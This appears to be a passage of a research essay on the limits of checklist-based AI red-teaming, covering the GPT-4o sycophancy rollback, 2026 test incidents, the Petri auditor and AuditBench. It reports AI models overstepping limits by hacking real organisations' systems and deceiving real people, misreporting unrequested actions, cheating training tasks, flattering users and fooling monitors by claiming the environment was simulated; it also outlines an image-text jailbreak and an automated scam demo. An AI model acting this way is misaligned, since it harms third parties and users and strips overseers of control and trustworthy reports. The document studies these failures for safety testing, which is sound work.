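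| Theme | Flagged by users | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Image analysis and software | 13% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Chatbot unable to respond | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| Crime and malicious acts | 2% | 36% | 8% | 4% |
| Racism, and race or gender bias | 4% | 6% | 3% | 42% |

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions don't provide broader coverage than their structured briefs, but the counts support this only weakly. The three largest clusters contain 56% of the STAR dialogues, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of those from DEF CON, so STAR's structured briefs produced the most concentrated sample. This isn't a flaw, because they deliberately focused on hate speech and stereotypes.

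They also point out that Anthropic's red teamers clustered around malicious uses, which were not a main target of the brief. But the brief, though open, was partly a list because it gave four sample topics. One was to ask for help with something illegal, such as robbing a bank, so the crowdworkers may have followed that example rather than choosing crime themselves.

The first three rows of the table are more informative. Those themes account for 49% of the conversations that users flagged but less than 1% of the red-teaming dialogues, so neither kind of brief led people to the areas where users most often complained. Someone told to make a chatbot say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" has little reason to check whether its code works. Many of the complaints in these areas probably concerned poor answers rather than dangerous ones. Weidinger and colleagues also didn't let red teamers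 upload files, which could explain why they have no dialogues about images. The exercises used different people, models and rules, and differences in writing style may have affected the map. Still, user complaints are one of the few ways to learn about failures without relying on a red-teaming brief.

Structured briefs can help testers find failures that no single entry describes. In the STAR data, neither race nor gender alone significantly affected how often the chatbot produced hate speech or stereotypes, but some combinations of the two did. An exploratory analysis suggested that the chatbot treated some groups of non-white women worse than others. Testers who worked through a list of races and then a list of genders could have missed this. But the random combinations come from a fixed set of elements, and Weidinger and colleagues warn that experts may find such briefs restrictive. They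 suggest that experts treat the elements as starting points.

After each dialogue, red teamers also recorded whether the chatbot had broken the assigned rule or any other. These records could have shown how often people come across failures they weren't looking for, but the separate annotators rated only the assigned rule, so an unexpected failure was recorded only if the red teamer noticed it and wrote it down.

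Feffer and colleagues also cite Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *EvalAssist*, as a warning that instructions can be too narrow or too broad. That study is about scoring answers, not searching for failures. Fifteen data scientists and engineers each wrote and refined criteria for an AI judge over six tasks. *EvalAssist* (2025), a later account of the same tool, reports that some users fitted their criteria too closely to a single example, while others wrote criteria so vague that the judge had to interpret the key terms. If the same happens in safety testing, a judge with an overly narrow criterion could pass a slight variation of the failure the criterion was written to catch. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing people varied examples before they settle on a criterion. They didn't measure how many failures any criterion caught.

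None of these studies measures how many failures people find that they were not told to look for. No published experiment seems to have given human red teamers narrow, broad and open briefs for the same system. Such an experiment would need to assign the briefs at random and count both the successful attacks and the distinct failures each group found, including failures outside its brief.

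## When an unlisted problem is overruled or noticed late

The wording of a red-teaming brief mainly affects which inputs testers try. After an input triggers a failure, someone still has to notice it, and the company has to act on it. Companies rarely publish enough to show how these later steps go wrong. OpenAI published such an account in May 2025, after it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT.

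### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also reinforced their doubts and anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects examples that users reported. In one, a user said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

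The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed them separately. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI describes several kinds of review before a release:

| Review | What it examines | Result for this update |
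|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (standard sets of test questions) | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model behaves in free conversation | Some testers said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No problem mentioned |
| User trial (an A/B test) | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

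OpenAI reserves red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new products, and does not say whether it red-teamed this update.

None of these reviews specifically measured sycophancy, and no evaluation required for release tracked it. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Some hazards are left off a list because the people who wrote it have never encountered them, but OpenAI already knew about this one, so a wider search for hazards would not have helped.

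The expert testers knew the Model Spec well, which gave them at least a weak cue to look for sycophancy. But some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing.

The user trial was also a poor check on this failure. It measured whether people liked the model, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had used similar ratings in training, so a good trial result partly confirmed that the training had worked as intended. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, attributes the failure to an excessive focus on short-term feedback.

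A few testers had a vague misgiving about the update, but its scores were good and users in the trial were satisfied. OpenAI released it, and later called this "the wrong call". Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks the company's biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and the user trial over the testers.

That reading is reasonable, but it depends on OpenAI's own account. Georgetown Law lists questions the account leaves open, including who authorised the release and how the update scored on particular safety measures. It is also unclear whether the testers were reacting to sycophancy or to some other change in tone, since OpenAI linked their reactions to sycophancy after it knew what had gone wrong.

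OpenAI noticed the problem soon after release. Staff watched user feedback and internal signals over the weekend, and by Sunday they knew the model was misbehaving. They changed its standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, to try some models first with users who volunteer to give feedback, and to give spot checks more weight. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had not arranged for anyone independent to verify the fixes.

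### What a vague warning is worth

In OpenAI's defence, testers probably have misgivings before many releases that turn out fine, and a company that stopped for every misgiving might release very little. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had misgivings about earlier updates. It had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, too few to judge reliably from its own records how well misgivings predict a fault.

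An invented example shows what a company would need to know. Suppose 5% of releases have a serious hidden fault, and testers voice unease before 60% of the faulty releases and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 releases:

| | Testers uneasy | Testers not uneasy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious hidden fault | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Sound | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The chance of a fault is 30 / 220, or about 14%, when testers are uneasy, compared with 20 / 780, or about 2.6%, when they aren't. Unease is therefore evidence of a fault, but 86% of the releases that worry testers have none.

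Whether to delay depends on what a delay costs and how much harm it would prevent. If p is the chance of a fault, and a delay would always find and fix it, delaying is worthwhile when:

p × harm prevented > cost of delay

Delaying a release that worries testers is justified only if the harm is more than about 7 times the cost of the delay. If testers aren't worried, the harm has to be 39 times the cost. So if the harm is 20 times the cost, the company should delay only the releases that worry testers. If it is 5 times the cost, the company should release everything, and if it is 100 times, it should delay everything for more testing.

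These thresholds assume that extra testing finds the fault. If it does so only half the time, the harm has to be about 15 times the cost of delay to justify holding back a release that worries testers. Extra testing is especially likely to miss the fault after a vague warning, because "it feels off" gives the next tester little to look for. A company could start by asking the uneasy testers which responses bothered them. This might take a few hours and could identify a specific failure to test for.

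OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, so users seemed to have little to lose by waiting for it. But a subtle change also seemed unlikely to do much harm, and OpenAI could withdraw it within days, whereas a company that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall every copy. In favor of waiting, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI says it had not focused enough on how many of them were asking for deeply personal advice.

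The favourable user trial should ease the testers' worries only if users like faulty releases less often than sound ones. In the invented example, suppose users like 90% of the sound releases but only 45% of the faulty ones, whether or not testers are uneasy. A good trial then lowers the chance of a fault from 14% to about 7%. But if the fault pleases users, they will like the faulty releases at least as often as the sound ones, and a good trial shouldn't reassure anybody.

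A rule that any tester can stop a release would also become harder to follow as the team grew. If 20 testers were each independently uneasy about 5% of sound releases, 64% of sound releases would make at least one of them uneasy. A company could do better by recording every tester's verdict before each release and comparing the verdicts with the faults found later.

Anthropic faced a similar choice with Claude Mythos 5, but this time the faint warning came from the formal tests, and people liked the model. In a post of 9 September 2026, Anthropic describes training two versions, one of which practised on tasks meant to teach it appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse on tests of whether it behaved as intended, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found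 that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now considers it a mistake to have left out the practice tasks, and their absence probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour in later incidents.

These two cases can't show how often companies should act on faint warnings. They are public because something went wrong, and companies have no reason to publish a post-mortem when they ignore a faint warning and nothing happens.

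### Unrequested actions during tests

OpenAI's testers at least noticed that something was wrong before the release. Several times in 2026, AI models took unrequested harmful actions during safety tests, and the testers did not notice for days or months.

Anthropic tests how well its models can hack by giving them exercises to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that some models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that built the exercises. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs.

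The earliest of these incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test and into another company's systems. Anthropic began its review two days later and, now that staff had a specific problem to look for, identified all three incidents by the next day.

The exercises measured hacking ability by whether a model retrieved the hidden information. That result didn't show whose computers the model had used, so somebody had to read the transcripts to notice the failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally had programs review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If, for example, the sample were a random 5% of the runs, the chance that it included at least one of the six would be about 26%,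 and the reviewing program would still have had to recognise the problem.

The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either. Anthropic stresses that it found the incidents through a proactive review. US Rep. Casar's office replies in a letter that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. The two claims are compatible, since Anthropic found the incidents itself, but only after learning what to look for from another company's disclosure.

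The first review also missed an incident because its automated search had skipped a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff discovered the skipped transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. One of those runs, from January, contained a fourth case of unauthorised access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The result is fairly reassuring about misuse of the internet, but a scan for web addresses provides little evidence about failures that don't involve any.

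The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, had a similar incident with a shorter delay. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them meant to deceive real people. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

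The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, and AISI had no monitoring specific to the exercise. Traffic through an anonymity network triggered the alert, so an agent that misbehaved without using one might have continued for longer.

During the runs, the evaluators were measuring whether agents could solve the exercise, and nobody was reading the logs for unsanctioned actions. Rarity doesn't explain the delay, since the counts imply that 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 contained such actions. Someone who read ten of the 43 at random would have had about a 93% chance of reading at least one of the nine.

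AISI may have had reason to expect the attacks. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that block hacking. Willison (2026) finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in those conditions attacked real targets, though he wrote this after the event. AISI says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A hazard can therefore be missing from a checklist because someone considered it months or years earlier and reasonably left it out.

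### When monitors and reviewers dismiss the evidence

Anthropic later tested whether its automated monitors would have caught the incidents. One monitor, which checks transcripts afterwards for sabotage and extreme recklessness, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half the actions.

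However, hiding a model's reasoning from the monitor isn't a general solution. In another of the incidents, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model hadn't mentioned it in its reasoning. Anthropic has since built monitors that can block an action as it happens, and reports that they catch this behaviour reliably, but it built them after learning about the behaviour.

People dismiss correct warnings too. Before the incidents became public, Anthropic used automated monitors to find faulty training tasks, including tasks that a model could complete by cheating. Anthropic says human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so some faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company was producing tasks faster than it could check them, and under that pressure a reviewer who has seen many false alarms can easily dismiss a real one.

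Anthropic took time to understand the incidents even after finding them. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September, after further experiments, Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on those statements. It now thinks the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless in pursuing their task.

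Anthropic had described milder forms of both problems in earlier reports on its models. As with sycophancy at OpenAI, the general problem was known, but the tests before release didn't include the conditions that brought it out. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

### From incidents to new checklist entries

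After an incident, a company can add the failure to its checklist. OpenAI did this with sycophancy, and Anthropic has built tests that recreate parts of the 2026 incidents. But a company has to choose which features of an incident to reproduce, and Anthropic's results show how much this choice matters. Each figure is the share of runs in which a model showed the behavior the test was designed to detect.

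| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action in a hacking exercise with no permitted solution | about 80% | about 30% | about 30% |
| Attempt to leave a restricted environment during ordinary coding work | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Attack like the one by OpenAI's models, in a simplified simulation | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, yet it would have passed a test modelled on OpenAI's incident. Mythos 5.1 looks worrying on the first test but safe on the second. The tests differ in several ways, so the figures can't be used to rank the dangers, but they show that a checklist entry based on one incident can miss a closely related failure. The results are also hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

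New checklist entries also depend on somebody reporting the failure. A user who enjoys being told they are right has no reason to complain, and neither does one who can't tell that a medical answer is wrong. The GPT-4o update's sycophancy was conspicuous enough for OpenAI to notice within days, but Georgetown Law reports experts' warnings that subtler sycophancy would be harder to detect.

Even failures that users report can take a long time to reach anyone who can act. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users runs into a particular serious failure, which is 500 people a week. If 1% of them report it and staff read one report in 50, staff will see a report of that failure about once every ten weeks, and may well treat the first one as an oddity.

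Some of those harmed, such as the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered, don't know that anything has happened. Public incident records can only include what companies or victims disclose. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, is dated 1 September and covers cases from April to July. Anthropic disclosed the January incident on 9 September, so anyone who wrote a checklist from that entry would not have known about it.

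Legal duties to report incidents have a similar limit. They begin when a company knows about an incident, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out, and few other developers could afford a search on that scale. A company that doesn't look may have nothing to report. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. This would help with incidents that staff notice and then forget or play down, but not with those they never notice.

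Later searches also depend on what a company has recorded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that, from May 2025 to April 2026, disabled filters for outside contractors giving feedback on Anthropic's models. It also turned off logging of anything the filters would have flagged, so no reviewer received those exchanges, and finding them later meant searching the raw transcripts.

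## Testing without a fixed list

If a company adds checklist entries only after incidents, its checklist won't cover a new kind of failure until that failure has caused an incident. Open-ended testing, which doesn't start from a fixed list, gives testers a chance to find a failure before users do. Software engineers have long done a form of this called exploratory testing, in which a tester chooses each test after seeing the result of the last one instead of working through prepared cases. AI companies now use both people and programs for open-ended testing, and both rely on lists more than the term "open-ended" suggests.

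### How people explore

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, the testers first ask what a product can do and where people will use it. They then identify harms that could follow and work backwards to ways of causing them. What they test therefore depends on the product. A model that summarises patient records deserves more attention than the same model used as a writing assistant, and there is no point trying encoded instructions on a model too weak to decode them.

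Testers can also change course when an approach fails. In one operation, they tried to get help with illegal activities from a model that reads both text and images. The model usually refused typed requests, but often complied when the testers wrote the instructions on top of a picture. A test set of only typed prompts would not have revealed this.

Testers' discoveries during open exploration can become a new hazard category, with a checklist for later testers. The team has held long conversations with chatbots while playing someone in distress, such as a person who is grieving or who talks about self-harm. It is now working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for other red teams. These will describe the situations to set up, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and sort the possible harms by severity.

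Another operation dealt with persuasion. Models are getting better at it, and the team thought existing benchmarks couldn't reliably measure its harms. Testers got a model to accept the aim of a scam, gave it information about persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech software so that it could speak with a victim. The result was a working demonstration of an automated scam.

Microsoft doesn't say how many failures its testers found that a benchmark would have missed, and it chose which five case studies to publish. All five also seem to start from a suspicion. A tester who wonders whether a model could run a scam already has something to look for, even without a list. The account is good evidence that exploration adds categories of failure, but it provides little evidence of how often testers come across a failure they hadn't thought of.

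### How an automated auditor works

Exploring by hand is slow, so several groups have built programs to do it. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an auditor language model tests a target model, and a third model acts as judge. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* follows a single audit from start to finish.

A person first writes a seed instruction, a short description of the situation or behaviour the auditor should explore. In this example, the auditor must play a user who is entering a manic episode without realising it, and see whether the target will support the user's destructive plans. The auditor then invents a situation by writing the target's standing instructions and an opening message, in which the user has been awake for two days and wants to empty their savings and drive to Nevada that night. If the target needs tools, such as a file system, the auditor makes up both the tools and their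 results.

If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a softer version, such as a spontaneous road trip with no mention of savings. Only the auditor retains a memory of the abandoned attempt. When the conversation ends, the judge scores it from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as unprompted sycophancy and cites the messages that support each score.

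Finally, researchers sort the transcripts by score, read the most interesting ones and revise the seeds. They can't read them all. Anthropic's first trial used 111 seeds, five auditor models and 14 targets, which makes 7,770 transcripts. Researchers will probably never see a failure that the judge scores low.

The invented situation may be the weakest step, because models can often tell an audit from real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code to work with. In tests of whether a model cheats on its task, their measure of how well audits pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Petri's third version has an add-on called Dish that runs the target inside the software it would use after release.

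Realism can also hide failures. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) made opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious and placed them later in the conversation. Several models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Researchers who read the transcripts found that some models had overlooked or ignored the opportunity, so a lower score didn't necessarily mean a safer model.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has built auditing models that take a description of a behaviour and write varied prompts to bring it about. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li et al., 2025), these prompts succeeded for every request in a subset of AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and made the target model state falsehoods 85% of the time. According to a profile of the lab in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, later agents look for realistic prompts that produce rare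 behaviours, and the researchers use the results to calculate a minimum for how often a model behaves that way. These agents could make testers much more likely to try an input that triggers a rare failure, but someone has to describe the behaviour first.

### The list inside the auditor

Petri has no conventional checklist, but the more than 170 seeds in its current version do much the same job. When Anthropic's researchers write new seeds, they spend most of their time listing a wide range of possible behaviours and situations. They recommend drawing ideas from real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. People who write hazard checklists use much the same sources, so seeds probably have some of the same gaps.

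A seed can be almost entirely open. One of Anthropic's examples tells the auditor to communicate only in up and down arrows and try to get the target model to act "misaligned", meaning against its developers' intentions. But Anthropic advises against vague seeds, because current models aren't good at inventing realistic situations from scratch. It recommends detailed scenarios and says that naming the behaviour being tested for can make the auditor more reliable, although the auditor may then push the target towards that behaviour unrealistically. Vague instructions did best in the simulation by Feffer and colleagues, but their attacker only had to write prompts, whereas Petri's auditor has to stage a whole situation.

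Some users write separate seeds and scoring rules for each known failure, as in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). Bloom, a companion tool to Petri, automates this by turning a description of one behaviour into a set of seeds and a matching dimension for the judge. This is a sensible way to study a known failure in depth, but it tests for failures specified in advance.

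The judge uses a second list, which in Petri's first version had 36 scoring dimensions, such as deceiving users and self-preservation. It scores every transcript on all of them, so it can detect deception in a test whose seed was about flattery. An ordinary checklist test with one scoring rule per category can't do this. Two of the dimensions, "misaligned behavior" and "needs attention", are broad enough to cover failures that nobody has named.

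Anthropic reports that the catch-all was among the hardest dimensions to get right. Judges sometimes marked a transcript as misaligned against the scoring rules, apparently because something else in it stood out. Adding other broad labels, such as "disappointing behavior", seemed to help. This observation is informal, but it suggests that judges use each label better when they have several for recording something odd.

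Petri's seeds and scoring dimensions both matter for detecting failures outside the usual range. *Distill to Detect* (2026) tests whether an auditor can find hidden preferences planted in models. According to the paper, Petri's standard settings under-report such preferences because no seed tells the auditor to look for them and no dimension tells the judge to score them. The researchers kept the underlying software but replaced the seeds, the scoring and the auditor's general instructions. They knew what kind of failure they had planted, but a company without that knowledge would have had no reason to change the settings.

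### Failures that no seed asked for

Anthropic has published two possible examples of Petri finding something its seeds did not specify, though neither is clear-cut. In the first, researchers running a wide range of seeds noticed that some models tried to tell outsiders about apparent wrongdoing by their fictional employers. In follow-up tests, models sometimes did so even when the documents described the supposed wrongdoing as harmless, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. This result was new, but Anthropic had already seen models report wrongdoing in earlier audits.

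The second example concerns Grok 4, a model from xAI. Its scores for deceiving users were unusually high, so Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts. They found that Grok 4 would often do something nobody had asked for and then misrepresent it when questioned. The judge had a dimension for each part of this pattern. The researchers used the deception scores to find the relevant transcripts, but they had to read them with an open mind to see how the two parts were connected.

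Anthropic doesn't report how many failures fell outside the seeds, so we can't tell how common they are. The hacking incidents of 2026 suggest that seeds leave important gaps. Anthropic has used Petri to help assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its tests didn't include the conditions behind those incidents. An auditor might have created those conditions on its own, but evidently none did.

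### Planting a failure on purpose

Open-ended testing is hard to evaluate when nobody knows how many failures a system has. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to misbehave in a particular way, then counting how many testers find the flaw without being told what it is.

Marks and colleagues set up an auditing game of this kind in 2025, and Anthropic later tried automated agents on it. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with tools for chatting, analysing data and examining the model's internal workings solved the game 13% of the time under realistic conditions. One problem was that it fixated on its early hypotheses, which limited its search much as a very short checklist would. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

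That is a large improvement, though perhaps smaller than it looks. If four agents each had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. With ten agents, it would be 75%. So if "many" means ten or more, either the agents tend to fail in the same way or combining their findings sometimes loses the right answer.

The same researchers built an agent that wrote a test for a behaviour from a description of it. Its tests correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs, and most of its failures involved subtle or rare behaviours. A third agent, which explored broadly with no description, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. These tasks differ too much to compare directly, but with success rates ranging from 13% to 70%, no single rate can represent open-ended testing in general.

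Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment, *AuditBench*, in which they planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They made four versions of a Meta model for each behaviour, 56 in all. They trained half the models on example conversations and half on invented documents that described the behaviour. They also trained every model not to confess, using a weaker method for half of them and a stronger one for the rest.

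The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It was told that the target had a planted behaviour, but not what the behaviour was. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and another model counted the run as a success if any of them was right. The agent investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools, for 896 runs per set.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
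|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri's standard seeds | 30.9% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's reply for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion means giving the target raw text to continue, outside the usual conversation format. When the agent used this or either of the other two prompting techniques alone, it did no better than with ordinary chat. The techniques helped only when a second model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the answers together. So the techniques were useful, but the agent didn't try enough different inputs without help.

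However, much of the gain depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. With text completion and a helper, the agent succeeded 87% and 83% of the time on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. The overall average of 58% implies a success rate of only about 31% on models that had learned from example conversations. A model trained on documents about its own flaw may well reproduce parts of them when asked to continue a text. Failures that arise by accident don't come with 40,000 training documents describing them, so the lower figure may be the better guide to real failures.

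### Did Petri's seeds get in the way?

The Petri result in the table bears on whether a list can make testers worse at finding what it omits. The agent had the same chat tools in both conditions, but in one it could also read 50 transcripts that Petri had produced from 106 fixed seeds. Sheshadri and colleagues report the results for two of the planted behaviours.

| Planted behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with chat and Petri transcripts |
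|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Concern for animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

The combined totals for these two behaviours are almost identical, at 77 and 78 out of 128, but the transcripts more than doubled the agent's success with one behaviour and cut it by over a third with the other. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the seeds mostly concern opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, which presumably have little to do with animals.

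The drop from 60 to 37 is what one would expect if material from an incomplete list drew the agent away from a failure it would otherwise have found. This is some of the most direct evidence of such an effect from AI testing, but the researchers picked these two behaviours out of 14 to illustrate a contrast, and the overall loss was less than five percentage points. Any extra tool might also distract a small model with limited time; the honesty tool contained no list of hazards and lowered the success rate much further. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could give one group of agents transcripts from a list that omits the planted failure and another group equally long transcripts on random subjects.

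Planted-failure tests also make the search easier. Every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behaviour, and the agent knows this. A company testing a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and people miss far more targets when targets are rare. Because the set has no clean models, it also can't be used to measure how often the agent would report a flaw that isn't there. A run can count as successful even if nine of the agent's ten guesses are wrong, but in a real audit somebody would have to check all ten.

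### Access to the inside of a model

Unlike most outside testers, a company can examine its own model's internal activity as well as its answers. In *AuditBench*, five tools for doing this raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. On models with the stronger training against confessing, tools that had worked on easier targets often made the agent perform worse.

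A model's internals may still contain a lot of useful information. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence about the hidden behaviour and still not help the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, couldn't separate the useful output from the noise, or had the right evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. A human specialist or a stronger model might do much better with the same tools.

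An ordinary account may not be enough for outside testers. The three best methods in the experiment don't need access to the model's internals, but they do require the tester to write some of the model's words for it or bypass the conversation format. Ordinary chat allows neither, and the agent succeeded in only about a third of runs with it. A company inviting outside testers may find it easier to help them by allowing these unusual forms of input than by opening up the model's internals.

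### What companies promise

The European Commission's code of practice requires some open-ended testing as part of analysing risks that a company has already identified. Companies commit to less in their own policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the company commits to a process, such as open-ended red teaming, for finding kinds of risk that nobody has identified before. All 12 scored between 0% and 10% on it, where 10% means the framework barely acknowledges the idea. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggest that red teaming may reveal new risks, and Nvidia says it may test for "emerging risks", but none of the three describes how it would look for them.

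All 12 frameworks also scored 10% or less on feeding red-teaming results back into their analysis of how harms could happen. So even if testers find something unexpected, the frameworks don't commit the company to doing much with it.

Some frameworks make it hard to add a new kind of risk to the list. OpenAI and Meta set conditions for including a risk, among them that it be measurable, severe, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. These conditions help a company concentrate on catastrophes. But testers usually can't measure a failure they have only just noticed, and a harm that builds up slowly over months of conversation might not qualify.

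The scores are based on what companies promise, and their practice can be better or worse. Microsoft scored 7% for identifying risks overall, the joint lowest result, although its red team has published a detailed account of how it looks for new harms. Anthropic scored no more than 10% on unknown risks, although its researchers built Petri. Stelling and colleagues ignored research papers because a paper may describe an experiment the company has since dropped. They assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten.

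A written promise to look for unknown risks would still be useful, because outsiders could hold the company to it. But the law may discourage companies from making one. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, so a company that includes this promise in its framework risks a fine for breaking it.

### Repeating a search and knowing when to stop

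An open-ended search is hard to repeat. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* explains that Petri's auditor normally makes up the files, the user's replies and sometimes the software around the target anew for each run. Two runs of the same seed can therefore be quite different tests. If a new model scores better than the old one, it may have behaved better or may just have faced an easier situation.

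The judge's scores also vary from run to run. When Anthropic had the same judge score the same transcripts twice, the correlation between the scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Anthropic argues that a little inconsistency is useful in exploratory work because it makes the judge less likely to miss the same group of transcripts every time. That argument is reasonable if a company runs the judge more than once.

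Researchers can make audits more repeatable by fixing more of the details in advance. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) stopped the auditor from returning to earlier points in a conversation, which made results easier to measure. But the search is open-ended largely because the auditor can go back and try something else. It may be better to let the auditor explore freely first and then turn anything it finds into a fixed test. Microsoft's testers did something similar when they checked an image generator for gender bias. They wrote prompts that didn't mention gender, ran each one 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

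Results also depend on who does the testing. Microsoft brings in specialists for subjects such as medicine and cybersecurity, where its usual testers and automated judges can't reliably tell whether an answer is dangerous. Automated auditors vary too. In Anthropic's first trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook itself for the target in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one faulty tool call in about 30%. No auditor was clearly the best overall. A company that reports an open-ended search should therefore say who or what carried it out.

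The hardest practical question is when to stop. A checklist test ends when the testers reach the bottom of the list, but an open-ended search has no natural end, so in practice it stops at a preset limit. Petri stops a conversation after a set number of turns, and the agent in *AuditBench* had to make its guesses after writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Reaching either limit does not show whether there is more to find.

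Microsoft's team thinks the work can never be complete and borrows a standard from computer security: continue until an attack would cost more than the attacker could gain. That standard works for deliberate attacks but not for a failure like the sycophancy in GPT-4o, which ordinary users ran into by accident and without effort. For such failures, a company would need some estimate of what remains unfound, and a week of searching without new findings doesn't provide one by itself.

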